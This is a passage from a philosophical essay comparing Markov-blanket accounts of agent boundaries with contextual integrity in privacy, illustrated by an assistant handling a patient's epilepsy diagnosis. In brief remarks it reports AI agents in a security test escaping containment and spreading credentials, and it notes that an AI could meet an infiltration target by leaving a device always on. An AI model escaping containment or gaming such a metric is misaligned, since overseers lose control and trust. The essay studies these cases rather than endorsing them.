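2. An agent responds to what it meets, so the model does not settle in advance which places it will occupy.
3. A set of variables that encloses the agent on one path will miss part of it, or enclose other things, on another.
4. No blanket in the model therefore contains the whole agent and nothing else.

Suppose Ana leaves the clinic and turns left to the pharmacy if she gets a message that her tablets are ready, and otherwise turns right towards home. A blanket around the left-hand route misses her whenever she goes home, while one around both routes also includes pavement and strangers. Waiting to see which way she goes doesn't help, because a blanket depends on the model's probabilities before anyone learns the values of the variables. Once an observer knows every value, all the variables are trivially independent,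 and any set of them would qualify. A modeller could instead give Ana one variable for each moment, wherever she is, but Demski pointed out that a modeller who can do this has already identified Ana and doesn't need a blanket to find her.

John Wentworth, another researcher on the theory of agents, replied that the argument defines a blanket too narrowly. A blanket can be any quantity calculated from the model's variables, not just a set of those variables, as long as inside and outside are independent once it is known. Demski illustrated this with the temperature and lighting at the surface of the skin. These have values whichever way Ana turns, although the calculation is complicated because it has to follow her skin. He then added a note to his post conceding that he had unnecessarily assumed that a blanket must relate neatly to a causal model.

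Wentworth himself was less sure that this settled the matter. He suggested that anyone who knows which calculation yields the blanket presumably knows where the agent is, so the simple picture still lacks an account of where the agent is. Demski disagreed, since a person can know that skin temperature, lighting and so on form a blanket without knowing where the skin is. Both points seem fair, because the description "Ana's skin" can stay the same while she walks about, but someone has to supply that description.

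Demski also named a likely drawback, the loss of the causal graph's arrows, which show what goes into an agent and what comes out. The temperature of Ana's skin summarises one set of places if she turns left and another if she turns right, so it is not a node in the physical graph and has no arrows. Critch needs arrows because his active and passive boundaries are channels for outward and inward influence. Demski found it hard to see how to recover them from quantities unrelated to a causal graph. Another reader noted that Critch already lets the division into parts depend on the state of the world, so his boundary can follow Ana. Demski suspected that this is equivalent to Wentworth's proposal, in which case it may have the same drawback.

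### Finding moving boundaries in data

An algorithm might learn the missing description from observations. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, built such an algorithm for moving boundaries. It labels each small element, such as a particle, as interior, boundary or environment. An element's label can change over time, but not directly from interior to environment. The algorithm then fits a few summary variables to the motion of all the elements, requiring that interior and environment affect each other only through the boundary.

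They tested it on a simulated Newton's cradle, the desk toy with five hanging balls. An older method of Friston's had found an object centred on the middle ball, no matter how the balls moved. The new algorithm most often labelled the swinging balls as the object and the resting balls as the environment. The boundary then consists of balls that briefly gain speed in a collision, so most of the time it contains no balls. The next most common solution made the resting balls the boundary, with the object swinging on one side and the environment on the other. Both solutions match ways people see the toy, as one pendulum or as two groups of balls that strike each other.

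The algorithm also followed a flame along a burning fuse, although the flame is made of different material at every moment. In some runs it labelled the burnt part of the fuse as the object instead, but those solutions scored worse. In a simulated cell, the algorithm kept changing the labels of eight particles, from nucleus to organelle to membrane and back.

These results answer Eisenstat's argument in practice, since the labels can follow a moving object, but they do not restore a single boundary. Beck and Ramstead say that a system has exponentially many possible blankets, and that a blanket by itself shows only one possible way to divide the system in two. In any medium whose parts affect only their neighbours, even an arbitrary patch has a blanket, whatever is going on inside it. By the same reasoning, a cubic metre of air in the waiting room has one. Beck and Ramstead choose among the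 candidates by parsimony, favouring the division that gives the simplest description of the whole system. They say their labels are useful for prediction but have no metaphysical significance.

Parsimony is a sensible rule for physics, but it doesn't guarantee a separate boundary around each person. If the simplest description of Ana's household treated her and her sister as one object, the algorithm would draw the boundary around both. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026), which applies the algorithm to cup design, similarly notes that it finds whichever blanket the data support best, with no guidance about what that blanket should mean or do.

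*Beyond Stationarity in Time Series* (2026) presents another method, for systems whose causal structure changes over time. It uses Markov blankets to identify which causal regime was in force at each moment, and reports success on synthetic data and on monitoring data from computer systems. The tests covered only linear relationships and two or three regimes, and the method had difficulty assigning moments close to a change of regime. An assistant that used such a method to track Ana's boundary might be least accurate when she most needed it, for example at the start of a seizure.

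### Objects and histories

So far, the only question has been how to group given pieces of the world, such as particles, balls and squares of pavement. Scott Garrabrant doubts that the world comes already divided into pieces. He contrasts dividing a set of objects with factoring a set of possible states, which means describing every state by a combination of separate features. Any division of objects gives a factorisation, because the features can be the state of the objects inside and the state of the objects outside. But many factorisations correspond to no division of objects. He calls a factorisation into an inside and an outside a "frame".

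Suppose Ana has a lamp in her house and her sister has one in hers. Each lamp can be on or off, so there are four possible states. A person can describe every state by saying whether each lamp is on, or by saying whether Ana's lamp is on and whether the two lamps match. The second description is just as complete as the first, but the match is not located in either house.

Statistics may not be enough to choose between factorisations. If Ana's lamp is on nine times in ten and her sister's is independently on half the time, the two lamps carry no information about each other. Ana's lamp also carries no information about whether the two lamps match, because they match half the time whether hers is on or off. But her sister's lamp carries 0.531 bits of information about whether they match. The probabilities therefore rule out only one of the three possible factorisations, the one into the sister's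 lamp and the match.

Garrabrant once hoped to discover a single underlying factorisation of the world, but wrote in 2022 that he no longer expected things to be so simple. He thinks that frames are important for things that are not lumps of matter, such as genes, memes and algorithms. Ana's diagnosis is another example, since it exists in her memory, the specialist's file, the doctor's note and her email. Garrabrant had used the word "boundary" only for divisions of objects, but he agreed with Critch's proposal that it also cover factorisations of this kind, including social ones.

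A researcher who writes as Dalcy raised a different difficulty, which remains even if everyone agrees on the objects. Mutual information depends on probabilities, so Critch's measures depend on which histories of the world are likely. Dalcy considers a glider, a stable moving pattern, in the artificial-life simulation Lenia. If the glider is alone in an otherwise empty world, many ways of dividing that world show little leakage because so little happens. If someone chooses to include histories with bullets and other patterns, those accidental boundaries are ruled out and the glider's own boundary may survive, but the result then depends on that choice.

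The waiting-room device shows how much this matters. Ana reaches for her tablets with probability 0.9 when it is on and 0.1 when it is off. The effect is the same in every row of the table, and only the habits of whoever operates the device differ:

| How often the device is on | Infiltration |
|---|---|
| Half the time | 0.531 bits |
| One time in a hundred | 0.025 bits |
| Always | 0 bits |

In the last row, the device influences Ana constantly. An observer who knows that it is always on learns nothing by checking it, so the measure is zero. An AI that wanted to keep infiltration low could meet its target by never switching such a device off.

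Dalcy concluded that boundaries should be defined by interventions, following Pearl's account of causation. In Ana's case, an investigator would switch the device on and off and compare what she does. The difference between 0.9 and 0.1 would appear however often the device normally runs. The choice of interventions matters, because almost any boundary would fail if the test included rearranging Ana's atoms. Dalcy allows that the physical world may have one true distribution over histories that all observers could come to share, which would remove the ambiguity. Without such a distribution, the investigator should start from the stable mechanisms in the world and test the interventions they could produce. This makes the choice of interventions less arbitrary, although somebody still has to decide which mechanisms count.

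Btesh, Bramley and Lagnado (2022), in *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing*, draw a more sceptical conclusion from the same distinction between observing and intervening. To work out what its actions do, an agent needs a causal model of its own boundary as well as of the world. They suggest this puts the blanket "in the eye of the beholder". If so, Ana's assistant would act on the boundaries in its causal model, and could mistake them for boundaries in the world.

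### How much remains fixed

The length of a time step is one of two more settings that affect the result. Suppose the assistant speaks a reminder half the time, and the reminder raises the probability that Ana thinks of her tablets from 0.1 to 0.9. At Critch's time step, the sound reaches her ears in one step and changes her thoughts in the next, so infiltration is zero. If an analyst records the world only at every second step, both stages happen between one record and the next. In the earlier record, the reminder is on its way but hasn't reached her ears, so the same harmless sentence now produces 0.531 bits of infiltration. With very short steps, by contrast, influence travels only between neighbours in each step, so almost any closed surface looks like a good boundary.

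The other setting is tolerance. Critch requires the forbidden influences to be "nearly" absent, so someone has to set a limit on how much influence is allowed. The device that runs one time in a hundred would pass a limit of 0.05 bits but fail a limit of 0.01 bits.

Once people have chosen the variables, the division into parts, the time step, the range of histories or interventions and the tolerance, whether a proposed boundary has a gap is a matter of fact about causal structure. For example, if an analyst assigned Ana's ears to the environment and left only her other senses in the boundary, the measure would detect the gap as soon as somebody spoke to her.

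Causal structure does not determine which boundary to protect when several have no holes. With suitable settings, the surface of Ana's brain, her skin and the walls of her house might all qualify. An AI that protected only the walls could let her sister do anything to her indoors. Developers would presumably choose Ana's body, because people matter morally and houses do not, and few would object. It would be harder to decide whether her stimulator, her phone and the assistant itself fall inside the boundary, and measuring infiltration more accurately would not settle that.

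## Boundaries as the norms of a social context

The theory of contextual integrity does not depend on whether a phone or an implant belongs to Ana, because it draws no line around her. It locates the boundary in the norms that govern flows of information. Nissenbaum builds the theory from four theses:

1. Privacy is the appropriate flow of personal information.
2. A flow is appropriate if it conforms to the informational norms of its context, or at least does not contravene them.
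3. An informational norm has five parts: the data subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information passes.
4. The norms are themselves open to judgement, by the interests of the people affected, by ethical and political values, and by the purposes and values of the context.

Each thesis adds to the one before, and a reader can accept the earlier ones without accepting the later ones. For example, someone might agree that privacy is the appropriate flow of information but deny that social norms determine what is appropriate.

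### Why privacy is not containment

On the first thesis, whether someone violates privacy by learning information depends on the norms of the social context. Nissenbaum therefore rejects containment, the idea that privacy consists in keeping information in. Suppose Ana is talking to her doctor while a nurse takes notes and a colleague of Ana's listens at the door. Both hear the same words, but only the colleague violates Ana's privacy. A cryptographer trying to keep the conversation between Ana and her doctor would count anything either listener learned as a failure. Nissenbaum also doesn't count every leak of data as a harm, or every collection of data as a violation.

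Her reason is partly strategic. If privacy meant secrecy, almost every useful exchange would reduce it, and people would constantly have to trade it against health, security or convenience. She thinks this puts privacy's moral standing at risk. Tenants give building owners details of their finances, and clients expect lawyers to share their educational credentials. In her view, neither exchange reduces anyone's privacy, because both flows of information are appropriate. She grants that secrecy is the clearer concept, but considers its legitimate scope very narrow.

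A rule that the assistant must never reveal medical information would appeal to an engineer because it is easy to state and fairly easy to test. But an assistant that obeyed it would also hide Ana's epilepsy from a paramedic treating her for a seizure.

### What a context is

The second thesis makes everything depend on contexts and their norms. A norm can be a law, a professional code, or an unwritten custom that people notice only when somebody breaks it. Nissenbaum gives the example of the anger people feel when a good friend reveals the details of their troubled marriage. She now says that purposes and values, above all, define a context, and she thinks she underemphasised them in earlier work. Purposes and values are also what people argue about most. Almost everyone agrees that healthcare should cure disease and relieve pain, but people disagree about whether prevention matters more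 than cure, and whether doctors should steer patients or follow their wishes.

Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, allows that a place affects what people expect through its social function as a home, a church or a hospital, but a context is still not a place. If Ana's manager sat beside her in the neurology clinic, the manager would not gain a doctor's claim to know her diagnosis.

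A context here means a social domain, not a technical platform. In 2012 the White House proposed a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, under which companies would use personal data in ways "consistent with the context in which consumers provide the data". Companies and campaigners both welcomed it, but Nissenbaum suspected that they agreed only because they understood "context" differently. She found four meanings in the debate: a technical platform, an industry, a company's business model and a social domain. She argued that only the last would change much. If context means a business model, for example, the company decides what respect for context requires.

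The same ambiguity could arise with Ana's assistant. If email were a context, one set of norms would cover her doctor's note, her payslip and the quarrel with her sister. If the provider's business model were the context, the provider could make almost any use of the note appropriate by writing it into the terms of service.

### The five parts of a norm

Suppose the assistant sends the doctor's note to the specialist who treats Ana, and the specialist must keep it confidential. Most people would not object to this. The table changes one part of the flow at a time.

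| Part changed | The new flow |
|---|---|
| Data subject | The specialist receives a colleague's diagnosis, which Ana had mentioned in an email |
| Sender | Ana's manager, who has heard a rumour, tells the specialist about her epilepsy |
| Recipient | The note goes to Ana's manager |
| Type of information | The specialist receives Ana's payslip |
| Transmission principle | The specialist receives the note on terms that allow its publication |

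Each change gives people a reason to object, although four of the five parts stay the same. In the theory, norms serve as a boundary by permitting some combinations of the five values and forbidding others. Changing any one value can make a permitted flow forbidden, even if the same amount of information travels the same distance.

A norm specifies actors by their social roles. It matters that a recipient is a doctor, for example, because doctors have particular training and obligations. The transmission principle is the least familiar part of a norm, and Nissenbaum compares it to a sluicegate. When somebody applies for a mortgage, a credit bureau may send the bank their credit report only after they sign a waiver. The signed waiver is the transmission principle in this case, a form of consent by the subject. Other transmission principles include confidence, sale, legal duty and reciprocity.

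A change in this part can go unnoticed, as it can when a camera is installed on a street. Nissenbaum argues that people can see the passers-by who see them, but cannot see whoever is watching through the camera, so the flow is no longer reciprocal. The camera still records only what a passer-by could see, which is why its defenders say it reveals nothing new.

Nissenbaum insists that a description of a flow must give all five values, since different people will otherwise fill the gaps differently. This is demanding, because even ten possible values for each part would give 100,000 combinations. She accepts shortcuts where circumstances fix some of the values, as in a hospital's records system, where the data subject is nearly always a patient. An assistant with access to all of Ana's email can rely on fewer such shortcuts.

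Five parts may also be too few. Anupam Datta, a computer scientist who helped to formalise the theory, urged Nissenbaum to add a sixth part for how the information is used, and she writes that she is increasingly persuaded. This matters because an assistant could use the diagnosis to steer Ana towards one treatment without sending information about her to anyone new, and the five parts would give little basis for objecting.

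The theory covers inference. Nissenbaum argues that a company that legitimately holds innocuous facts about a person is not automatically entitled to use whatever it can infer from them. The norms for the inferred fact still apply, and there may be good reason to restrict the facts that reveal it. She cites the American Social Security number, which came under tighter restrictions after people saw how much fraud it made possible. Ana's calendar raises the same issue. A manager may normally see when an employee is busy, but if the entry for Thursday reads "neurology clinic", the assistant has a reason to show the time and hide the title.

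### Ana's diagnosis, sent twice

*Privacy in Context*, an online glossary by Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, sets out a procedure for applying the theory. The evaluator identifies the context, describes the flow by its five values, finds the relevant norms and compares the flow with them. If the flow conforms to the norms, the analysis ends. If it breaches one, or if no norm covers it (a "lacuna" in the glossary's terms), the evaluator then judges the practice on its merits.

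In the first run, the specialist's office asks for the doctor's note before Ana's next visit. The context is healthcare, and the data subject is Ana, as a patient. Her assistant, acting for her, is the sender, and the specialist is the recipient. The information is a diagnosis, shared in confidence for treatment. People who treat the same patient may normally share her diagnosis on these terms, so the flow conforms to the norms of the context and the assistant can send the note.

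In the second run, the manager asks why Ana will be away on Thursday, and the assistant considers sending the same note. The recipient is now her employer, and the terms are different because a manager does not have a doctor's duty of confidence and would not use the note to treat her. Healthcare norms keep diagnoses from employers unless the patient chooses to tell them. Workplace norms entitle a manager to know that an employee will be absent, but not usually the medical details. Sending the note would therefore be a breach.

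Nissenbaum treats a breach as only a *prima facie* (at first sight) violation. The legitimacy test in the fourth thesis has three layers.

The first is the interests of everyone affected. Ana could lose a promotion and might be embarrassed. Her employer might like to know which employees are likely to be ill, but the manager can arrange cover for Thursday without knowing why Ana is away.

The second layer is ethical and political values, such as fairness and autonomy. It would be unfair to pass Ana over because of a condition that didn't affect her work, and she would lose the chance to decide whom to tell.

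The third layer concerns the purposes of the context, and Nissenbaum regards it as the theory's distinctive contribution. Patients who fear their information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors, keep changing doctors or avoid care. This harms their own health and may harm other people's, which defeats the purpose of healthcare. All three layers favour the existing norm, so the assistant should confirm the appointment and leave out the diagnosis.

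The third layer does not always favour the data subject. Nissenbaum accepts that the purposes of healthcare may justify giving a patient's information to public health officials against the patient's wishes, for example to contain a disease. Suppose Ana drove a delivery van for her employer. A seizure at the wheel could kill somebody, so there would be a much stronger case for telling the employer something. Because the theory has five parts to adjust, the disclosure can be partial. A doctor might tell the employer that Ana must not drive for now, without saying why.

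### The presumption in favour of established norms

In both runs the assistant started from the existing norms. Nissenbaum defends this starting point by arguing that an established norm usually represents a settled compromise between many interests. This is only a presumption, because many new flows of information are beneficial, and a theory that always favoured custom could describe people's expectations but would give no grounds for criticising them.

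In *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change*, the philosopher of technology van de Poel (2022) still finds the approach too conservative. A technology might reinforce an existing injustice without breaking any established norm, so someone applying the theory might miss it. If employees at Ana's firm have always had to tell their managers about any illness, an assistant that sent the diagnosis would be following custom, even if the custom were unjust.

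Nissenbaum anticipates this objection. She writes that critical theorists may call her settled compromise a fiction, because practices often become established when they suit the powerful, and she hopes the legitimacy test will expose such cases. In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) define norms as legitimate insofar as they support rather than undermine the purposes and values of their context. The firm's custom would probably fail this test, since it gives employees a reason to avoid being diagnosed.

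An assistant following the glossary's procedure would never apply the test, because sending the diagnosis conforms to the custom and the procedure stops once a flow conforms. Nissenbaum originally presented the test as a comparison between an old practice and a new one that disrupts it. By her 2019 article, she had come to think that an evaluator can map a flow and judge it directly, with no earlier practice to compare. Developers could therefore test the norms before giving them to an assistant, without waiting for a breach.

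In *Balancing Caution and the Need for Change*, O'Neill (2023) replies to van de Poel in defence of a generalised version of the theory, which covers all human values and not only privacy. O'Neill argues that the presumption in favour of existing norms should vary in strength. It is stronger for older norms, which have had longer to prove useful and lose their bad side effects, and weaker when people understand well what a norm does or when circumstances have changed a lot since it arose. The presumption can be overridden even for an ancient practice, and O'Neill imagines an evaluator who concludes that artificial wombs would serve a society's deeper aims better than pregnancy does.

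On this view, Ana's assistant should defer heavily to medical confidentiality, which is centuries old, and much less to recent practice for software that reads people's email. But O'Neill also holds that evaluators must ultimately appeal to their own ends. This is hard to avoid when the evaluator is a person, but an AI evaluator would ultimately be using its own ends to decide which human norms to keep. The people who rely on it would therefore have good reason to make that judgement themselves.

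Gradual change is harder for the theory to handle. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, the law professor Diamantis (2025) argues that companies could shift norms in steps too small for anyone to challenge, and that each step would be acceptable under the theory. An assistant might first tell managers that an employee has an appointment, later that it is a medical appointment, then that it is at a hospital, and finally that it is at a neurology clinic. Each message differs little from what managers have come to expect. Diamantis quotes Nissenbaum's earlier admission that the framework seems to offer no buffer against such shifts.

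The legitimacy test gives some protection, because the last message should fail it however gradually the practice arose. But people's ideas of what a context is for can also drift, and a widely used assistant could cause the drift. If millions of copies named the clinic, managers would soon expect to be told, and the assistant would then be following a norm it had created.

### Would two evaluators agree?

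Diamantis's more basic complaint is that the theory does not determine its own results. Diamantis argues that a neutral judge who sincerely applied contextual integrity to disputes between individuals and companies that collect data would face two kinds of uncertainty.

The legitimacy test in contextual integrity includes freedom, democracy, efficiency, security and many other values, but does not rank them. It also does not settle whether the purposes of a context outweigh general moral values. A company that never discloses a practice has clearly violated privacy under a theory based on consent, but Diamantis suggests that there may be no clear-cut violations at all under contextual integrity, since some value can be found on either side. Diamantis adds that contextual integrity must be less determinate than its rivals "as a purely mathematical matter", because judges applying it have to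 balance more contested values.

That last step doesn't follow. Additional values make a decision harder when they conflict, but they can also agree, as all three layers did about Ana's manager. They can also help resolve a conflict between other values. Nissenbaum introduced the third layer partly so that the aims of the particular context could help decide between freedom and security.

The other uncertainty is about which context applies, and the criticism is stronger here. When a practice is new, evaluators often borrow norms from an older context that resembles it. Nissenbaum compared web search to research in a public library, where borrowing records are confidential, and concluded that search histories should be confidential too. Diamantis replies that Google would describe its users as consumers of a service, or as an audience for advertisers, and that these descriptions are also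 accurate. The library comparison can also be used to argue for less privacy. Diamantis had to show a driving licence to get a child a library card, so by the same reasoning Google could demand identification before every search.

Prégent (2025), in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, objects to borrowing norms from another context. According to the theory, norms get their authority from the context that shaped them, so it is unclear why they should have any elsewhere. The result also depends on which context is used for comparison. Newspapers and television news are public sources of knowledge too, and their norms favour open access. An evaluator who compared web search with them might find no breach, and so would never reach the legitimacy test meant to correct mistakes. Even evaluators who agree on the context may disagree on the norm. After the attacks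 of September 2001, American libraries were subject to both a professional code that kept borrowing records confidential and a law, the Patriot Act, that gave the government access to them.

The same dispute could arise over Ana's assistant. If it resembles a personal secretary, it should keep what it reads to itself, but if it resembles a free email service, its provider might claim the right to analyse her messages. Prégent concludes that when a technology severely disrupts the norms of a context, contextual integrity can assess it only in retrospect.

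An assistant could rely on the theory with more confidence when it passes information between people in familiar roles than when the recipient is its own provider. For example, there are long-established norms about whether Ana's manager may see the doctor's note, and they still apply when software sends it, but none about whether a provider may keep a copy.

Nissenbaum and her collaborators concede much of this criticism. Nissenbaum says it may be impossible to find established norms for some new flows, though she thinks other accounts that rely on social norms do no better. In such cases she would still map the five values and evaluate the flow directly, a process she calls "messy, uncertain, and burdensome". Engelmann and Nissenbaum acknowledge that some flows may not be covered by any norm. The appropriateness of such a flow can be indeterminate, but they add that the flow can still be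 legitimate or illegitimate.

Nissenbaum recommends consulting experts in the field concerned, such as doctors and teachers, rather than experts in privacy, to find existing norms. Developers could also ask the public. Nissenbaum cites two large studies she ran with Kirsten Martin, in which people's judgements of described situations were sensitive to all five parts of a norm. But *Group discussion improves discrimination between privacy contexts* describes a tendency to approve of data sharing whatever the context, so a simple poll might make people seem more permissive than they would be on reflection. Even careful answers may not apply elsewhere. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of thirty experts, notes that AI agents may work across cultures and organisations with conflicting assumptions about autonomy and acceptable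 risk.

Diamantis doesn't claim that any rival theory is better, and suggests three repairs. The theory could give priority to one party's view of the context, rank the values in the legitimacy test, or add some universal prohibitions. Diamantis doubts that the result would still be contextual integrity. The first repair is awkward for a judge, who must be impartial, but it suits an assistant that works for Ana. When she and a company describe a context differently, the assistant can start from her description, which avoids some of the uncertainty a court would face. The powerful still have influence, since a company builds the assistant and may profit from her data.

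Her sister's question about the appointment is still difficult. Families differ in what they tell one another, and neither medical codes nor workplace customs help, so the procedure may well find no norm that settles it. The sister is worried and would like to help, but Ana may have reasons, not mentioned in the email, for not telling her. The assistant can ask Ana. If it can't reach her, the two possible mistakes are not equally serious, because it can tell the sister tomorrow what it wrongly withheld today but can't take back a diagnosis. That favours silence about an ordinary appointment, though not if the sister is writing because she has just found Ana unconscious.

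## Cases on which the two conceptions disagree

The causal and contextual accounts agree about many ordinary exchanges. When Ana describes her symptoms to her doctor, nothing bypasses her boundary and nobody breaks a norm. The table covers harder cases. For each one, it lists the assessment under contextual integrity and the infiltration and exfiltration at the step where the case happens, calculated with Critch's formulas and the probabilities from the earlier examples.

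| Case | Infiltration | Exfiltration | Contextual integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's doctor tells her employer that she has epilepsy | 0 | 0 | Breach |
| A friend repeats Ana's secret at dinner, and a guest tells her employer | 0 | 0 | Breach |
| Ana agrees to a brain scan, and only her neurologist sees the result | 0 | 0.531 bits | No breach |
| A hidden device alters Ana's judgement without using information about her | 0.531 bits | 0 | No verdict |
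| A shop's AI infers epilepsy from Ana's purchases | 0 | 0 | Breach, unless the norms for health information allow it |
| A website records Ana's clicks, or an app her coordinates | 0 | 0 | No verdict until somebody interprets them |
| Ana's nerve stimulator sends raw readings to its maker | 0 | Above 0 | No verdict until somebody interprets them |
| Bob secretly hurts minds that Steve cares about | 0 | 0 | No verdict, unless Bob passes on information about Steve |

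"No verdict" means the theory has no informational norm to apply, which is different from permission. A score above zero doesn't by itself establish a violation, because Critch counts a crossing as a violation only when it overrides somebody's decision rule.

### Onward disclosure

When the doctor tells Ana's employer her diagnosis, exfiltration is zero because Ana had already disclosed it herself. An observer who knows the whole environment knows what the doctor remembers and is about to say, so Ana's own memory of the diagnosis doesn't help predict what the employer will hear. Under contextual integrity, the same disclosure breaches healthcare norms. Nissenbaum gives two examples with the same structure: a priest who reveals a confession and a census bureau that passes its raw data to the immigration service.

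A longer chain does not change the causal score. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) describes a secret that passes from a friend to a dinner guest and then to the employer of the person it concerns. Suppose the secret is whether Ana has epilepsy, both answers are equally likely beforehand, and each of the three speakers gets it wrong one time in ten. The employer then hears the truth about 76% of the time and gains about 0.2 bits of information. Ana could lose a promotion even over a rumour this unreliable. Yet exfiltration is zero at every step, so no way of combining the steps could reveal the leak.

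KC and colleagues call this kind of harm compositional. Every step is lawful by itself, the harm would not have happened without every step, and the whole chain carries information out of its original setting against the norms of that setting. Reviewing only one step would not reveal this harm. But the dinner conversation by itself violates contextual integrity, because the friend broke the norms of friendship by repeating something Ana had told them in confidence.

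The main example, a less obvious one, concerns a cancer survivor who has a legal right not to declare an old diagnosis to insurers. The survivor tells a chatbot with a memory feature that they fear the cancer will return, and later asks it to help with an insurance questionnaire. The chatbot's draft never mentions cancer, but it refers to regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break. The survivor submits the draft, and the insurer's software rates them as a higher risk.

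Exfiltration is zero here too, since the survivor typed the confession and sent the form. Because the survivor is the sender in the last step, a rule that people may always share their own information would allow it. KC and colleagues expect some lawyers to object that the chatbot broke data-protection law when it reused the notes. They reply that the company's declared purpose, "personalised assistance", covers the reuse. The fault is easier to identify using contextual integrity, because the chatbot moved something the survivor had said for comfort into an insurance application. The chatbot would have left out the hints if it had used only notes from similar situations.

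Onward disclosure can also happen among AI agents without anyone planning it. During an internal security test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents got past the measures meant to contain them and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. KC and colleagues report that the agents left notes in shared file storage, where agents working on other tasks found them, and that exposed credentials spread this way. An assistant that kept Ana's diagnosis in such storage could disclose it without sending a message about her.

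### The scan and the hidden device

An agreed brain scan gives the opposite result to the doctor's disclosure. Suppose Ana lets her neurologist scan her brain on the understanding that nobody else will see the scan. The flow conforms to healthcare norms, and Critch wouldn't call it a violation either, because Ana decided to open her boundary. But the formula gives the same 0.531 bits whether or not she agreed. An AI that ranked events by exfiltration would therefore rank the scan as worse than the doctor's disclosure, while most people would consider the disclosure worse.

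The causal account handles the hidden device better. Suppose the device in the waiting room sends the same pulses whoever is sitting there. It needs no information about Ana and reveals none, so an evaluator describing the flow has no data subject or type of information to enter. Datta's suggested sixth part, for how someone uses information, would not help, because the device uses no personal information. On the causal account, infiltration is 0.531 bits, and most people would readily call the device a serious wrong.

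This is a limit of the theory's scope, not an error in it. Nissenbaum treats informational norms as only some of the norms of a context, and healthcare surely has another norm against secretly altering a patient's judgement. Under O'Neill's generalised version of the theory, the device could count as wrong on that ground. Under the privacy theory, there would be a violation only if information had flowed inappropriately, for example if the operator had used Ana's medical records to tune the pulses. Even then, the violation would be just as serious if the operator had obtained the records and never switched the device on.

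### Inference from purchases

Nissenbaum discusses the American retailer Target, which analysed purchases to identify pregnant customers. Suppose a shop's AI similarly infers that Ana has epilepsy after she buys a pill organiser, a shower seat and a set of plastic cups. It is right nine times in ten about customers like her, half of whom have epilepsy. Its conclusion carries 0.531 bits of information about whether she has epilepsy, as much as the scanner revealed about her decision.

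Critch's formula doesn't register any of this. Call the AI's conclusion *C′* and the purchase records *R*. The conclusion belongs to *E′* and the records already belong to *E*. The AI works from the records alone, so once they are known, Ana's interior makes no difference to what it concludes:

P(*c′* | *r*, *v*) = P(*c′* | *r*)

Exfiltration is therefore zero, however accurate the inference is. Without conditioning on the environment, the mutual information between Ana's interior and the AI's conclusion would be 0.531 bits. But that measure would also count her doctor's memory of everything she had said. It would cover all the information about Ana held outside her, rather than only the information that bypassed her actions.

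Infiltration is also zero. If the AI forecasts what Ana will do next but doesn't share the forecast, the forecast doesn't help an observer who already knows her thoughts.

Lakin's informal explanation in *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* is broader than the formula, because it treats being predicted as something people may want to evade. Ana could pay cash or shop elsewhere to avoid being predicted. She would be protecting the link between her interior and her actions, but Critch allows that link without limit, so the formula would give an AI that relied on it no reason for her to be careful.

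A detailed simulation of Ana raises another difficulty. In AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), an interview on an AI safety research podcast, Garrabrant points out that when one agent simulates another, the same structure appears in several places in the causal story. Pearl's diagrams do not easily represent one variable as an abstract copy of another. Once the copy exists, it is part of Ana's environment, so an AI can question it at length without exfiltrating anything from her.

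This result would change if Ana's boundary enclosed the copy, because reading the copy's thoughts would then count as exfiltration. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* discusses a possible basis for such a boundary in functional decision theory, where an agent treats as itself every part of the world that runs its decision procedure. But someone would first have to decide how similar a program must be to count as Ana, and Critch notes that this only moves the problem of drawing boundaries from physical space into a space of algorithms. The shop's AI would probably still not violate Ana's boundary, since a guess based on three purchases is too unlike her to count as a copy.

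Contextual integrity applies to the shop's inference, because the norms for health information still govern a condition that somebody has inferred. But Nissenbaum doesn't think those norms automatically apply to the purchases that reveal the condition. An evaluator has to judge the resulting flow of information separately from the reasoning that made it possible. She compares the inference to a fertiliser bomb, which isn't acceptable just because its ingredients are harmless.

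Other writers apply the same approach to AI agents. *SkillPrivus* (2026) audits "skills", which extend what an agent can do. It flags a skill that infers a new sensitive attribute outside its stated task, but doesn't treat inference as a violation in itself. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers a borrower who gives a lender her name and address, from which the lender's AI agent infers that she is a woman in a small town. It treats the inference as a flow that she did not start and could not have refused. The theory doesn't quite fit this case, since the lender already had the information it needed for the inference and nobody outside sent it anything. To apply it, an evaluator has to count the agent as the sender and the lender as the recipient.

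Nissenbaum's 2019 article discusses inferred information at length, so *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) goes too far in claiming that contextual integrity leaves such information out.

An inference can also be false. Engelmann and Nissenbaum describe "proxy hopping", in which a model infers one thing from data and then another from that inference. In one experiment, researchers inferred people's emotions from how they walked, which was itself inferred from a phone's motion sensor. Errors can build up with each inference. If a model's conclusions about Ana were no better than coin tosses, they would carry zero bits about her by any measure, but her manager might still believe them. Contextual integrity still provides grounds to object to sending the manager a claim about her health, because the claim is about her.

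### Data without meaning

The same critics have a stronger case about fine-grained data such as browsing records. Nissenbaum calls the lowest level of such data "data primitives", which include mouse clicks, bare satellite coordinates and motion-sensor signals. She compares a primitive to an impression in wet sand. Someone who looks closely sees a footprint, and a tracker may recognise the size 10 print of an escaped prisoner. Norms apply to these later descriptions because people understand them, but nobody has a norm for impressions in sand or for the electrical pulse a computer registers when Ana presses a mouse button.

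This causes trouble for engineers, who must decide what data to collect before anyone has interpreted it. A manufacturer of lighting and heating controls for large buildings told Nissenbaum's circle that privacy couldn't be designed into its system, which recorded only temperature, light and motion. But the readings could reveal where people were and how many were in a room. In another case, researchers used phone sensor data to predict whether the phone's owner had an impulsivity disorder.

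Mutual information is defined for any signal, whether or not anyone understands it, so the causal account seems well suited to this problem. But exfiltration includes only what leaves Ana without passing through her actions. A click is an action, and her coordinates follow from her movements, so exfiltration is often zero for the primitives that worry Nissenbaum most. Exfiltration would include primitives that come straight from Ana's interior, such as brainwaves, which are also on Nissenbaum's list, or raw readings from her nerve stimulator, if the stimulator counts as part of her.

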